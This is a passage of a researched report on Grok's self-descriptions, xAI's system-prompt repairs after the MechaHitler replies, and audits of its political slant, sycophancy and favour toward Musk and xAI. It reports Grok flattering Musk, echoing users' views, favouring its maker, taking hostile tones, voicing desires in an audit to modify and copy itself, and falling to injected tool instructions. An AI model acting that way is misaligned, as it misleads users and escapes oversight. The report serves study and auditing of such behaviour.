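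The researchers argue that such consistency goes beyond role-play, though they don't claim that Grok suffers. An expanded version of the paper supports part of that argument. Across 525 sessions with versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, they tried to make the themes disappear. When they started a fresh chat for every question, 96 percent of the thematic material remained. Telling the models that their account was wrong had no clear effect, and Grok produced more of this material in a mock performance review than in therapy. So the models were probably already inclined to produce this story before the conversation began.

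Grok's readiness to tell a story about its past is weak evidence that it has a stable self. Someone who asks about its early years assumes that it had some, and training is the only past a language model can describe. Grok's training data includes descriptions of how developers train models, along with many therapy blogs and memoirs. It could combine these into a story about its own training without remembering any of it.

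Gemini's answers show where such memories can come from. It said a "100 Billion Dollar Error" had changed its personality. This was a mistake about the James Webb telescope in a 2023 advertisement for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. After the ad, Google's market value fell by about $100 billion. The researchers were talking to Gemini 3, a much later model, so it was describing a news story about a predecessor as its own experience.

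The amount of distress also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Grok's Expert mode scored 47 out of 72 for trauma-related shame when it got the questions one at a time, and 1 out of 72 when it got the whole questionnaire at once, a format in which Grok often recognised the test. In the later experiments, the models averaged 13.1 out of 21 on an anxiety scale with a warm interviewer, which is in the moderate range for a human, and 0.04 with a neutral one. They had recognised the scale in all of these sessions, so recognition can't explain this second gap.

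Finally, the three companies' models gave nearly the same account of themselves. Every pair scored at least 0.947 on a measure of how similar their mixes of themes were, where 1 means identical. Grok's answers focused more on evaluation and vigilance, and Gemini's more on shame. Accounts of separate lives should differ more than this, so the overlap makes more sense if all three models learned from similar text.

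### Telling the sources apart

Grok's description of itself can come from training text, a live search, or the current conversation. The answer looks the same in each case, so identifying the source requires changing one of them at a time, over many runs. The system prompt has to stay the same throughout, or be absent, because it can also supply a name.

| Suspected source | What to change | Sign that it is the source |
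|---|---|---|
| Training text | Ask in a new chat with search switched off | The answer appears anyway |
| Live search | Switch search on, then replace the results with pages that give an invented name | The answer follows the pages |
| Conversation | Keep search off and add earlier messages that use an invented name | The answer follows the messages |

The name on the planted pages should be invented, because a real one may already be in the model's training data. If the pages called Grok "Hitler" and Grok gave that name, the name could still have come from somewhere else.

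Goodside's five separate chats make the conversation an unlikely source for the surname. The launch date nearly rules out training, and the notes that cite recent X posts suggest the surname came from search. A run with search off would have settled the question. The source of the suspension answers is less clear because users asked in public threads full of other people's theories, and Grok may have drawn on both those theories and a search in the same reply.

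Khadangi and colleagues ran a version of the first test by using fresh chats, and their results suggest that the answers come from training. They also propose assigning the models different identities as a further check. If Grok were told that it is Gemini and then described the telescope error as its own, its account of its past would depend on the name in its prompt.

None of these tests could settle the dispute over Grok's OpenAI answer, because stray web pages and distilled examples both end up in the model's parameters, and the refusal would appear with search off either way. Somebody at xAI would have to look for the phrase in the first Grok's web data and fine-tuning examples to find out which it came from.

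## How xAI repaired the prompts and what happened afterwards

In its July 2025 apology, xAI said it had removed the outdated code behind the MechaHitler replies and reworked the system. Its other known repairs that month were prompt edits. It changed the X reply bot's prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July, and Grok 4's app prompt over roughly the same days. The two products had gone wrong in different ways, and xAI gave them different instructions.

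### Three edits to the reply bot

Late on 8 July, California time, xAI deleted the reply bot's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Neumann and colleagues date this edit to 9 July, probably because of the time difference. They also reproduce lines from two more edits.

On 12 July, within a day of its apology, xAI restored the permission in new words: "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated." The new sentence only allows politically incorrect claims, whereas the old one pushed Grok toward them. Press reports also quoted a demand for empirical evidence that isn't in this sentence, so xAI probably put it elsewhere in the prompt or revised the wording.

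In the next sentence, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms". xAI had just blamed the MechaHitler replies on three lines, in one of which Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people. The new sentence closely resembles that line but doesn't mention politically correct people.

Another passage, probably from the same weekend, gave the bot "a fantastic sense of dry humor", allowed vulgarity and included the line "You never parrot the crap from context." That line reversed the old instruction to mirror a post's tone and context, and might have stopped the bot from repeating a slur already in a thread. It would have done less to prevent the surname remark in the Steinberg thread, because Grok apparently wrote that remark itself to match the mood.

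On 15 July xAI deleted that passage. In the same edit it told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also told Grok to give its "own reasoned perspective" if a user asked about such preferences. None of the four prompts xAI published in May contained Musk's name.

The new line covers both kinds of search that users had seen Grok 4 run, for Musk's posts and for posts by the @grok account. However, it only bars Grok from basing an answer on those posts. Grok can still read Musk's posts, arrive at his position and present it as independent analysis, and readers couldn't tell whether the posts had changed its answer. The second half of the instruction, which tells Grok to reason its way to a view, may be more useful. In the published traces, Grok noted that it had no opinions and then searched for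 somebody else's, and this instruction gives it an alternative.

### What xAI told Grok 4 about itself

The app, where users had caught Grok searching for Musk, runs on a separate prompt. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that by 13 July this prompt contained a comment from xAI rejecting the practice and promising a fix to the model. So xAI regarded the prompt edits as a stopgap. If the comment was an ordinary template comment, xAI's software would have removed it before the prompt reached the model, and it would not have affected Grok's answers.

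On 15 July xAI announced a longer instruction, which Willison (2025) copied from GitHub. It applies when a user asks about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences". In these cases "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and Grok should "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". Grok should also avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked" to the end of the instruction.

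The ban on searching is the strongest part because it works before any outside text reaches the model. If Grok obeys it, a question about its surname no longer brings in the MechaHitler meme, and "Who do you support?" no longer brings in 19 posts by Musk. Without the words "even when asked", a user could still get the meme by telling Grok to search for its surname.

Because the ban covers questions about Grok's behaviour, it also stops the model from looking up what it did after training, which it can learn only from outside text. If a user asked Grok to look up why it was in the news last week, it would have to answer from its own knowledge, which doesn't include those events.

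*Don't Change My View* prints a complete Grok 4 prompt from that summer. The prompt also requires Grok to reject "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" when they turn up in search results. It allows Grok to ignore a format that a user imposes on a subjective political question, such as Willison's demand for a one-word answer. It still permits politically incorrect claims, in the same wording as before.

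This prompt has no line about independent analysis and doesn't mention Musk. In the product where users had found Grok consulting him, xAI relied on the general rule about preferences. That rule doesn't cover questions like "Should we colonize Mars?", which don't ask for Grok's own preference, so Grok could still begin its research on them with Musk's posts.

| Instruction | Prompt | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
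|---|---|---|---|
| "never parrot the crap from context" | Reply bot, until 15 July | Repeating other users' words | Agreeing with them in new words |
| "independent analysis" | Reply bot, from 15 July | Citing Musk, xAI or an earlier Grok as the reason for a view | Reading their statements and reaching the same view |
| Avoid searching, "even when asked" | App | Outside text about Grok entering the model's input | Anything the model learned in training |
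| Reject vulgar earlier posts by Grok | App | Copying old replies that turn up in a search | News reports that repeat what was in them |
| "the identity you already know" | App | Adopting an outsider's description, if training has supplied another | Questions that training has not settled |

### An identity the prompt doesn't describe

xAI told Grok 4 to trust its "own knowledge and values" but did not write any values down. The prompt opens with the model's name and maker, and most of what follows is about tools, subscriptions and formatting. "The identity you already know" therefore has to refer mainly to something the model learned in training.

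xAI had done better in May with its line about Grok 3.5, which gave Grok a fact to hold on to as well as a warning about false sources. In July xAI supplied the distrust without the fact.

This is enough for questions about a surname. The prompt calls the model Grok 4 and gives no surname, so a model that can't search has good reason to answer "none". But the prompt gives Grok no position on a war or an election, so Grok can decline to answer, weigh the arguments, or give whatever position its training made most likely. If its training made it tend to agree with Musk, it could do so from memory, because text about Musk's opinions is widely available online.

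Users discovered that Grok was searching for Musk's views because the app displayed its queries. A model that had learned Musk's positions and followed the ban on searching would leave no such evidence. Fewer searches for Musk would show that Grok was following the instruction, but not that his views had less influence on its answers.

### Praise for Musk in November 2025

Four months later, around the release of Grok 4.1, the @grok account began to praise Musk extravagantly. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that it insisted he excelled at "absolutely anything". Grok said he was funnier than the comedian Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* adds that Grok called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness", ahead of the basketball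 player LeBron James, and smarter than Albert Einstein. xAI appeared to be deleting the posts.

Musk wrote that Grok was "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model does something its developer tried to prevent. He had given a similar explanation in July, when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

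There is some support for this. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025), citing Rolling Stone, reports that users were baiting the bot with increasingly absurd questions. Somebody who asks whether Musk would be better than Jesus at rising from the dead is hoping for a silly answer. But The Daily Beast points out that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk without being steered to. Baiting can explain the later screenshots, taken when everyone knew the joke, but not the praise in reply to open questions.

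In the reported match-ups, LeBron James, the boxer Mike Tyson and the actor Tom Cruise all lost to Musk, which counts against the idea that Grok was flattering every name a user mentioned. But people shared the funniest results, and nobody seems to have published a proper comparison. A tester could replace Musk with another well-known billionaire, keep the rest of the question the same, and repeat it many times in fresh chats. If the other billionaire also beat LeBron James at fitness, Grok would have had a general problem with such questions. If only Musk won, the cause would have to be specific to him, such as his ownership of xAI or the amount of praise for him on X.

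The July instructions would not have prevented the flattery even if they had all still been in place and Grok had followed them exactly. xAI had told the reply bot not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs, but Musk had not claimed to be fitter than LeBron James. He called himself fat in the same post in which he blamed adversarial prompting. The July instructions also did not tell Grok to praise him.

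### Whether Grok 4.1 was to blame

The timing suggests that the new model may have caused the flattery. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, after sending a growing share of traffic on its website, X and the phone apps to early versions between 1 and 14 November. If the model alone was responsible, some users on X should have seen the flattery in the first half of the month. But The Verge, in a report that VentureBeat dates to 20 November, described people pointing out the praise over the previous day. Either few people noticed it earlier or something else changed that week. xAI may also have changed the live prompt, since it updated its public prompts on 18 November.

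After the MechaHitler replies, xAI tested the bot with different instructions removed and published a cause. It doesn't seem to have done the same in November, and Musk's remark is the only explanation from the company's side.

xAI's own sycophancy scores do show that Grok 4.1 was easier to lead than Grok 4. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the production system prompt, so nothing in that prompt was enough to keep the rate down. Gizmodo also found the new model eager to please. The site wrote to it as an invented parent who wanted to stop an adult child from transitioning. ChatGPT 5.1 "pushed back hard" against the same parent.

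These results make Musk's explanation more plausible, since a model that accepts a wrong answer in chemistry may also accept the premise that Musk is the best at everything. They also put much of the responsibility back on xAI, which had measured the weakness before blaming users for exploiting it. But the test contains misleading suggestions about facts, and it doesn't measure whether Grok favours Musk when the user suggests nothing.

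In blind comparisons during the trial period, people preferred Grok 4.1's answers to its predecessor's 65 percent of the time. Developers often use such preferences in training, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so this training could make a model flatter its users. It is less clear how it would make a model flatter the company's owner, whom many of those users dislike.

### The promised fix to the model

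xAI does not appear to have documented the fix it promised in July 2025. Its cards for Grok 4.1, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 don't mention the searches for Musk, and none reports a test of whether Grok adopts its owner's opinions. The omission goes back to the launch of Grok 4, which xAI released without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called that "reckless" and gave the searches for Musk as an example of undocumented behaviour, according to Fortune (2025).

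xAI may have made the fix without announcing it. The flattery in November doesn't disprove this, because a model could stop copying Musk's opinions and still exaggerate his talents. Outsiders just have no before-and-after measurement to check.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the company's work on a related problem, agreement with the user. During reinforcement learning, another language model reads Grok's answers and judges how severe any undesirable behaviour is. The training software lowers the reward for answers that show such behaviour.

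| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a user's wrong suggestion about a fact | 7% | 19% (Thinking), 23% (Non-Thinking) | 4% |
| Gives substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | Not reported | 35% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Assists misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |

(The figures for Grok 4.20 are for its ordinary mode. It also has a mode in which several agents work together.)

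Grok 4.20 did much better than Grok 4.1 when a user was wrong about a fact or had a delusion, but no better than Grok 4 when users held different opinions. To test the effect of users' opinions, xAI takes a real question such as "what do you think of all the UFO sightings" and adds that the user believes aliens are real, or that they aren't. The two answers can reasonably differ somewhat, because Grok is replying to different claims. But Grok 4 also consulted Musk's posts when asked this kind of "What do you think?" question. A model without a settled opinion can adopt the user's as easily as its owner's, and xAI's training doesn't seem to have changed this much.

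xAI improved Grok 4.20's ability to follow system prompts and reports that this also made the model more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse (last row of the table). Such a model should more reliably obey a prompt repair like a rule against searching for Musk. It might also be more likely to obey a harmful block of instructions like the one xAI's software restored on 7 July 2025.

Text from outside sources may also have become more of a risk. AgentDojo tests whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. These attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time against Grok 4.20, compared with 2 percent against Grok 4 with added safeguards in its system prompt. xAI doesn't explain the difference, and the two tests may have used different safeguards.

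### Grok's specification in 2026

Nobody outside the company can now read Grok's full current instructions in an official source. As of late September 2026, xAI's public repository had not changed since November 2025. The company's model cards describe the prompts only briefly. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says that system prompts steer the model toward "honesty and maximal truth-seeking" without making it refuse harmless requests. SpaceXAI dropped "maximal" from the Grok 4.6 card a month later. Both cards say the prompts place special emphasis on misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company doesn't seem to have published any principles for Grok's character or for how it should handle questions about its owner.

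The Grok 4.5 card includes a measure of what xAI calls epistemic bias. It counts how often the model favours one side of a contentious issue or gives an opinion where it should stay neutral, and Grok 4.5 did so 20.4 percent of the time. An opinion on a contentious issue can therefore count as a fault, whereas in July 2025 xAI had told the reply bot to answer questions about its preferences with its "own reasoned perspective". It isn't clear which policy applies now, and the Grok 4.6 card omits the measure. xAI released both models first to software developers and office users, with the consumer apps and X to follow, so these figures don't describe the Grok that was answering people on X at the time.

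xAI has published a little about how Grok describes itself. In an audit of Grok 4.20, testers asked what it would do if it had no duties or constraints. It expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. It also consistently denied having first-person experiences. These answers are the nearest thing in the cards to an "identity you already know", but xAI presents them as an observation and doesn't indicate whether it trained Grok to give them.

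At an August 2026 meeting with SpaceX employees, which the company posted on X, Musk said that Grok would learn from internal data: "In a way, it will be trained on you." He told the staff to think of themselves as the AI's parents and said it would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, which he considered a good thing. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* reports that SpaceX has not specified which data it will use.

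This plan could undermine the repairs of July 2025, when xAI told the reply bot not to base its answers on the company's stated beliefs. If a future Grok learns those beliefs from employees' writing, it will treat them as part of its own analysis, and the instruction will not exclude them. Finke and Casper considered this route to accidental loyalty. The strength of the effect would depend on the data, since internal messages might contain many opinions about Musk, while engineering notes about rocket valves contain few.

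### Grok on Musk's company in November 2026

Grok can still embarrass its owner. On the evening of 8 November 2026, Musk replied on X to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true. Grok called them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and quoted posts from the account, including one that called "Nazi" a compliment. In a later reply, it said Musk had replied to the account and reposted it several times before. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports the exchange.

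The answer about the account is evidence that Grok does not always protect Musk, though the question was easy to research because the account's own posts supplied the answer. The two replies together are less reassuring, because Grok largely endorsed a meme Musk had chosen to engage with when he asked about it, and confirmed his critic's suspicion when the critic asked a pointed question about him. Grok may have based both answers on the evidence, though Landymore regards the meme as racist and misleading. Or it may have favored the answer each person seemed to want, as Grok 4.20 often did in xAI's test with opposite beliefs. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to ask Grok both questions from accounts with no visible connection to either side, and then again with the sympathies reversed.

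## Tests of the same Grok model under different prompts

A Grok reply on X depends on the trained model, the system prompt, the thread and chance, and a screenshot doesn't separate their effects. A tester can separate the effects of the model and the prompt by asking the same model one question many times and changing only the system prompt. Because the model is fixed, any consistent difference between the answers has to come from the prompt. An opinion that survives every change of prompt probably comes from training.

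xAI's own scores rarely show how the same Grok model behaves under different prompts. For example, xAI tested both versions of Grok 4.1 with the production system prompt, so the results don't separate the prompt's effect from the model's. But API customers can write their own system prompts, and xAI has published many of its old ones, so outsiders can run a Grok model with an old prompt and see what changes.

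### The New York Times replay

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, a New York Times analysis from September 2025, tested Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder reports that the Times put the questions to Grok through the API under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. According to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the Times examined thousands of answers. If most of them came from this test, each question had about 50 answers or more across all the prompts, enough to average out much of the randomness in Grok's answers.

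One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". When only the prompt was changed, to the 6 July version that encouraged politically incorrect claims, Grok answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". This was the side Musk preferred. In June he had complained about a reply in which Grok called right-wing violence deadlier, a claim that several studies support. The July answer doesn't strictly contradict that claim, because it is about the number of incidents rather than deaths.

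The Decoder reports that Grok's answer to how many genders there are changed under the later prompts. The 8 July version answered "potentially infinite". By 11 July, Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there are two. The new prompt, which told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", is probably the edit that Neumann and colleagues date to 12 July. That weekend's instructions on humour and vulgarity may have contributed to the dismissive wording.

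By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times quoted by FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts. That means at least 21 answers moved right, about 14 moved left and about six didn't move. The Decoder says Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which is a different claim from saying that it moved left. If Grok had only stayed on the left, its training would have been limiting the prompt's effect. The answers that moved left did change in response to the prompt, but in the opposite direction from the one Musk presumably wanted.

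heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers grew more conservative from May onward, except after the first update following the MechaHitler replies, which moved them significantly to the left. xAI reversed this within days. The update was presumably the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line late on 8 July. If the "potentially infinite" answer came from that version, the gender example compares one of Grok's most left-leaning prompts with the next one and overstates the shift over the whole period.

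The Times suggested that the leftward answers may show a limit to what Musk can change. Alternatively, the prompts may have strengthened a mixture of views the model already had. *Don't Change My View* summarises earlier research as finding that language models tend to be liberal on social issues and often libertarian on economic ones. A prompt that makes a model more suspicious of authority could push it toward supporting both lower taxes and fewer restrictions on abortion. That would fit heise's report that the gap between subject areas widened, but it fits the answers on discrimination less well, since a libertarian would usually oppose new rules there too.

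### How close the replay came to Grok on X

Because the replay changed only the prompt, it is good evidence that editing a few lines can change Grok's stated opinions without retraining. It therefore supports the suspicion that the prompt change of 6 July caused the rightward answers users noticed that weekend. It explains much less about Grok's praise of Hitler on 8 July, because by then xAI's software had added old instructions that were missing from the published prompts and would also be missing from a replay of them.

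The replay also had no thread for Grok to copy. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 requests to the reply bot, with Grok's answers, from March to May 2025. Of these requests, 79.8 percent were replies in existing threads. More than half asked for information or a fact-check, and 12.5 percent asked Grok to debate or take a side. A bare survey question is therefore an unusual request for the bot, although the Times did want to measure political opinions.

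On X, Grok could also search, but the replay apparently left this out. The omission could matter a lot for an instruction to distrust the media. If the input contains ten news articles, Grok can discount them, so the instruction may change the answer more than it would if Grok had only its training to rely on. Search could also weaken the instruction's effect if the articles contain figures that Grok would otherwise have got wrong. The replay doesn't show which effect is larger.

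xAI also changed the model during the period, launching Grok 4 on 9 July, so no single model can reproduce both the bot of mid-May and everything xAI ran in late July. Grok's answers in the replay may therefore differ from the ones it gave on X on those dates, though the comparison between prompts is still valid. The set of 41 questions is also small, and counting how many answers changed treats a slight change of emphasis the same as a complete reversal.

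In WBUR's best example, which comes from the live bot, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern he often raises. The timing suggests that Musk's response led to the change, but this was not a controlled test. xAI may have edited the prompt, or Grok may have found Musk's complaint in a search and adjusted its answer.

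### Whether Grok without a prompt is neutral

The Times put the same questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison shows that the prompts caused the slant, but not whether xAI intended each shift. Musk's public promises to fix particular answers are better evidence of intent.

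The baseline is not strictly neutral, because xAI also shaped that model when it chose the training data and the answers to reward. Promptfoo tested Grok 4 through the API on 2,500 political statements and had another model score each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). Grok averaged 0.655, close to Claude Opus 4 at 0.646 and to the right of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.718 and GPT-4.1 at 0.745. By this measure, Grok had the same left-of-centre lean as its rivals, the lean Musk had been complaining about.

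Promptfoo's figures, however, depend on its instructions, which told the models to take a definite stance in one sentence and not to hedge or claim neutrality. Grok landed near one end of the scale on 67.9 percent of the statements and near the middle on 2.1 percent. A model that would normally present both sides couldn't do so under these instructions, so they may partly explain Grok's "extreme" personality.

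ChatGPT and Gemini can differ widely, so similarity to them doesn't identify a midpoint either. In a Washington Post test of six chatbots in 2026, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, Grok 4.3 in 40 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 percent. Gemini presented both sides in the rest. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, which reports these figures, points out that presenting both sides isn't always accurate, since some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

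Removing the whole prompt takes out the model's name, maker, tone and formatting rules as well as the political lines. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o could not reliably identify itself without a system prompt, and Grok might likewise answer as a generic assistant without one. Removing individual lines, as xAI did to find the cause of the July replies, makes it easier to tell which line caused a change in the answers.

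### Noticing a changed prompt from outside

The Times could replay the prompts because xAI had published them. *Don't Change My View* tests a method for cases in which the developer changes a prompt without telling anyone. It adapts a statistical test called Prompt Detective, which works like this:

1. The tester asks the model a set of open questions, several times each, and keeps the answers.
2. Later, the tester asks the same questions again.
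3. A separate program turns every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The tester averages the lists in each batch and measures how similar the two averages are.
5. For each question, the tester shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again. This is repeated many times.
6. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits are as dissimilar as the real batches, the test reports a change.

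For Grok 4, the baseline was the real system prompt from xAI's GitHub page. The altered version kept its structure and tone but added a conservative Christian worldview. GPT-4o wrote general questions to bring out a person's political, social and religious outlook. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't.

Those 37 comparisons all used the same altered prompt, so they show that the method reliably detects one fairly blunt change. Shorter artificial prompts tested it on more varied changes. Some cast the model as a believer in a particular religion, and others as a believer in a conspiracy theory who must never mention the belief. Across two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4, the method detected 407 of 417 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 183 controls.

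The test doesn't measure which way the answers moved or whether the change matters. Even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can trigger it. It also assumes that the model stays the same, so an update to Grok could look like a new prompt. It would work best as an alarm, after which somebody scores the answers for political direction, as the Times did. That would have been useful in July 2025, when the reply bot's prompt contained lines that xAI hadn't published. The researchers would have liked to include a biased prompt that xAI had used, but the company never released the wording of the South Africa instruction.

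### Grok copying the tone of users

The reply bot's threads are harder to study than its prompt, because researchers can't repeat the same conversations on X with politer users. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected 182,707 public threads involving the bot from March to early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that detects abusive and obscene language. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09 percent, and three people read all 366.

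The readers found that Grok rarely became abusive unprompted. Some users had told it to play a character. One, for example, asked for a translation in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. In other cases Grok copied a user's hostile tone without being told to. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, and then swore at Grok. Grok swore back but still gave an ordinary, factual explanation of what heat does to muscle proteins. It copied only the user's style here, whereas in the Steinberg thread on 8 July it also copied the prejudice.

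The researchers didn't count copied tone separately or measure how often Grok stayed polite when somebody insulted it, so their data can't show how likely a hostile message is to produce a hostile reply. The 0.09 percent is the rate of all flagged language. They call it a conservative lower bound because X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them.

Detoxify flagged no threats or attacks on anyone's identity in the collection, even though the collection covers the day of the MechaHitler replies. Those replies may have been deleted, or the sample may have missed them by chance, since the researchers sampled July at about half the usual rate. Detoxify may also have missed some attacks, because a remark about a Jewish surname can be antisemitic without containing an abusive word.

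xAI changed the bot's instructions on tone during those months, so the same threads could support a better test. A researcher could pick out messages that insult Grok and compare the rate of hostile replies before and after each edit. *@GROKSET* doesn't report that comparison.

### How Grok's opinions compare with Musk's

No published audit seems to have scored Grok against a list of Musk's own positions. The closest evidence is matches on single topics. In the Washington Post test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. On trans rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position, which The Decoder says matches Musk's exactly and suggests that somebody intervened. Intervention is possible, but a test with many questions will produce some matches by chance.

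*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, which found Grok 4.3's answers on abortion closer to Musk's public statements than Grok 3's, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems on five topics. A scripted user reveals a political view in small talk, then asks the question and presses twice for a direct answer. Only the user's politics vary, and they are assigned at random. Two language models from different developers score the answers, and the author checked their scores against human scores.

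On abortion, the systems treated the same users very differently:

| System | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Moves toward conservative users, gives liberal users centrist answers |
| GPT-5.5 | Answers most users and moves toward each one's view |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Answers strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else, without moving toward them |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Declines to take a position with nearly everyone |

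Grok also extended this to gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned, and it conceded more to climate sceptics than the other systems did. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, the harmless control topic. So the systems that held back on abortion were able to adapt to the user, and their developers had probably trained or instructed them not to do so on abortion.

These results make it harder to say what Grok "thinks". Even within a single release, Grok 4.3's answer on abortion depended on who seemed to be asking. Auditors who pose every question as an anonymous user would miss this, and averaging the answers across users would give a result that many users never see.

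These tests also can't distinguish agreement with Musk from conservatism in general. Musk shares many of his positions with others on the American right, so a model could learn them from right-leaning training examples unrelated to him. The most informative test would be to ask several companies' models questions on which Musk and most conservatives disagree, and compare the answers.

### Favour toward the maker

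There are better measurements of whether Grok favours its company. Finke and Casper, whose study of unfavourable news stories put xAI's models first for favouritism, had to allow for some scandals being worse than others and some models being kinder in general. They had judge models rate each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, averaged the three ratings, and fitted this equation:

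$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

Y is how favourable an answer is to the company in the story, and μ is the overall average. The equation accounts for how favourable the model's answers are in general (α), the seriousness of the story (β), the leniency of the judge (γ), the wording of the question (ν) and random variation (ε). χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it isn't, so θ measures how much more favourable a company's models are to their maker than to other companies, after accounting for the other terms. The researchers then shuffled the unexplained variation a million times to see how large θ would get by chance.

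They calculated a score for each model as well:

| Model | Favour toward its maker (θ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.183 | 0.161 to 0.205 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.133 | 0.109 to 0.157 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.130 | 0.107 to 0.154 |
| Grok Build 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.103 to 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.037 | 0.014 to 0.062 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.031 | 0.007 to 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.000 | −0.023 to 0.020 |

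All three xAI models are well above zero, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual release. It barely changed when the researchers allowed for stories that broke after a model's training data ended. They also checked whether the judges favoured their own makers and found no sign of it. The researchers sent the questions through an API, not the Grok app or X, so those products' prompts are unlikely to be the cause.

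The score measures a difference between models, and can't show which of them is right. If other companies' models were unfairly harsh on xAI, an accurate Grok would look biased. The models might also have recognised that they were in a test. Claude sometimes did, and Anthropic's models were quicker to suspect that a story was fabricated when it was about Anthropic. But two Claude models sometimes warned the user that Anthropic had made them, and no other model, including Grok, did this.

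Promptfoo's numbers don't support its claim that Grok is "harsher" on Musk's companies. Grok averaged 0.514 on statements about Musk and his companies, compared with 0.655 overall, but a lower score on Promptfoo's scale means further to the right, not more critical. A model that opposed stricter regulation of Tesla would probably score low, even though it was defending the company.

Neither study gives a separate figure for Musk. One of Finke and Casper's 25 questions is about how the story reflects on the company's chief executive, but they combine its results with those of the other questions. Lehr and colleagues found that models' favour toward chief executives partly followed the identity in the system prompt, but they did not include Grok in that experiment.

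Lehr and colleagues also tested whether telling models to be neutral reduces this bias. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assess job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, each with some link to one AI model or its rival. The models' ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated half of these experiments with a system prompt that included an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the rate was 64.9 percent. xAI's July 2025 instruction to base answers on "independent analysis" is more specific because it names Musk and xAI, but it also depends on the model detecting its own bias.

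## Why a model takes on the character its context suggests

In the New York Times replay, a few lines about the media, political correctness and tone also shifted Grok's answers on government and the economy. None of the three lines that xAI blamed for the MechaHitler replies mentions Jews or Hitler. One explanation for such wide effects, from research on other models, is that a model may treat an instruction partly as evidence about who is speaking, and then write what that speaker would write.

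### An instruction as evidence about the speaker

A model's pre-training text comes from millions of people, and the model predicts it better if it can work out what kind of person is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by a model with only pre-training. In the story, Linda wants a job reference from David, a former colleague who secretly wants the same job, and David writes her a lukewarm one. A model can hardly produce that ending reliably without some representation of what David wants.

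*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because their values stay the same. A few sentences can therefore reveal a lot about what the same speaker would write on another subject.

The idea can be written as a sum over the characters who might be speaking:

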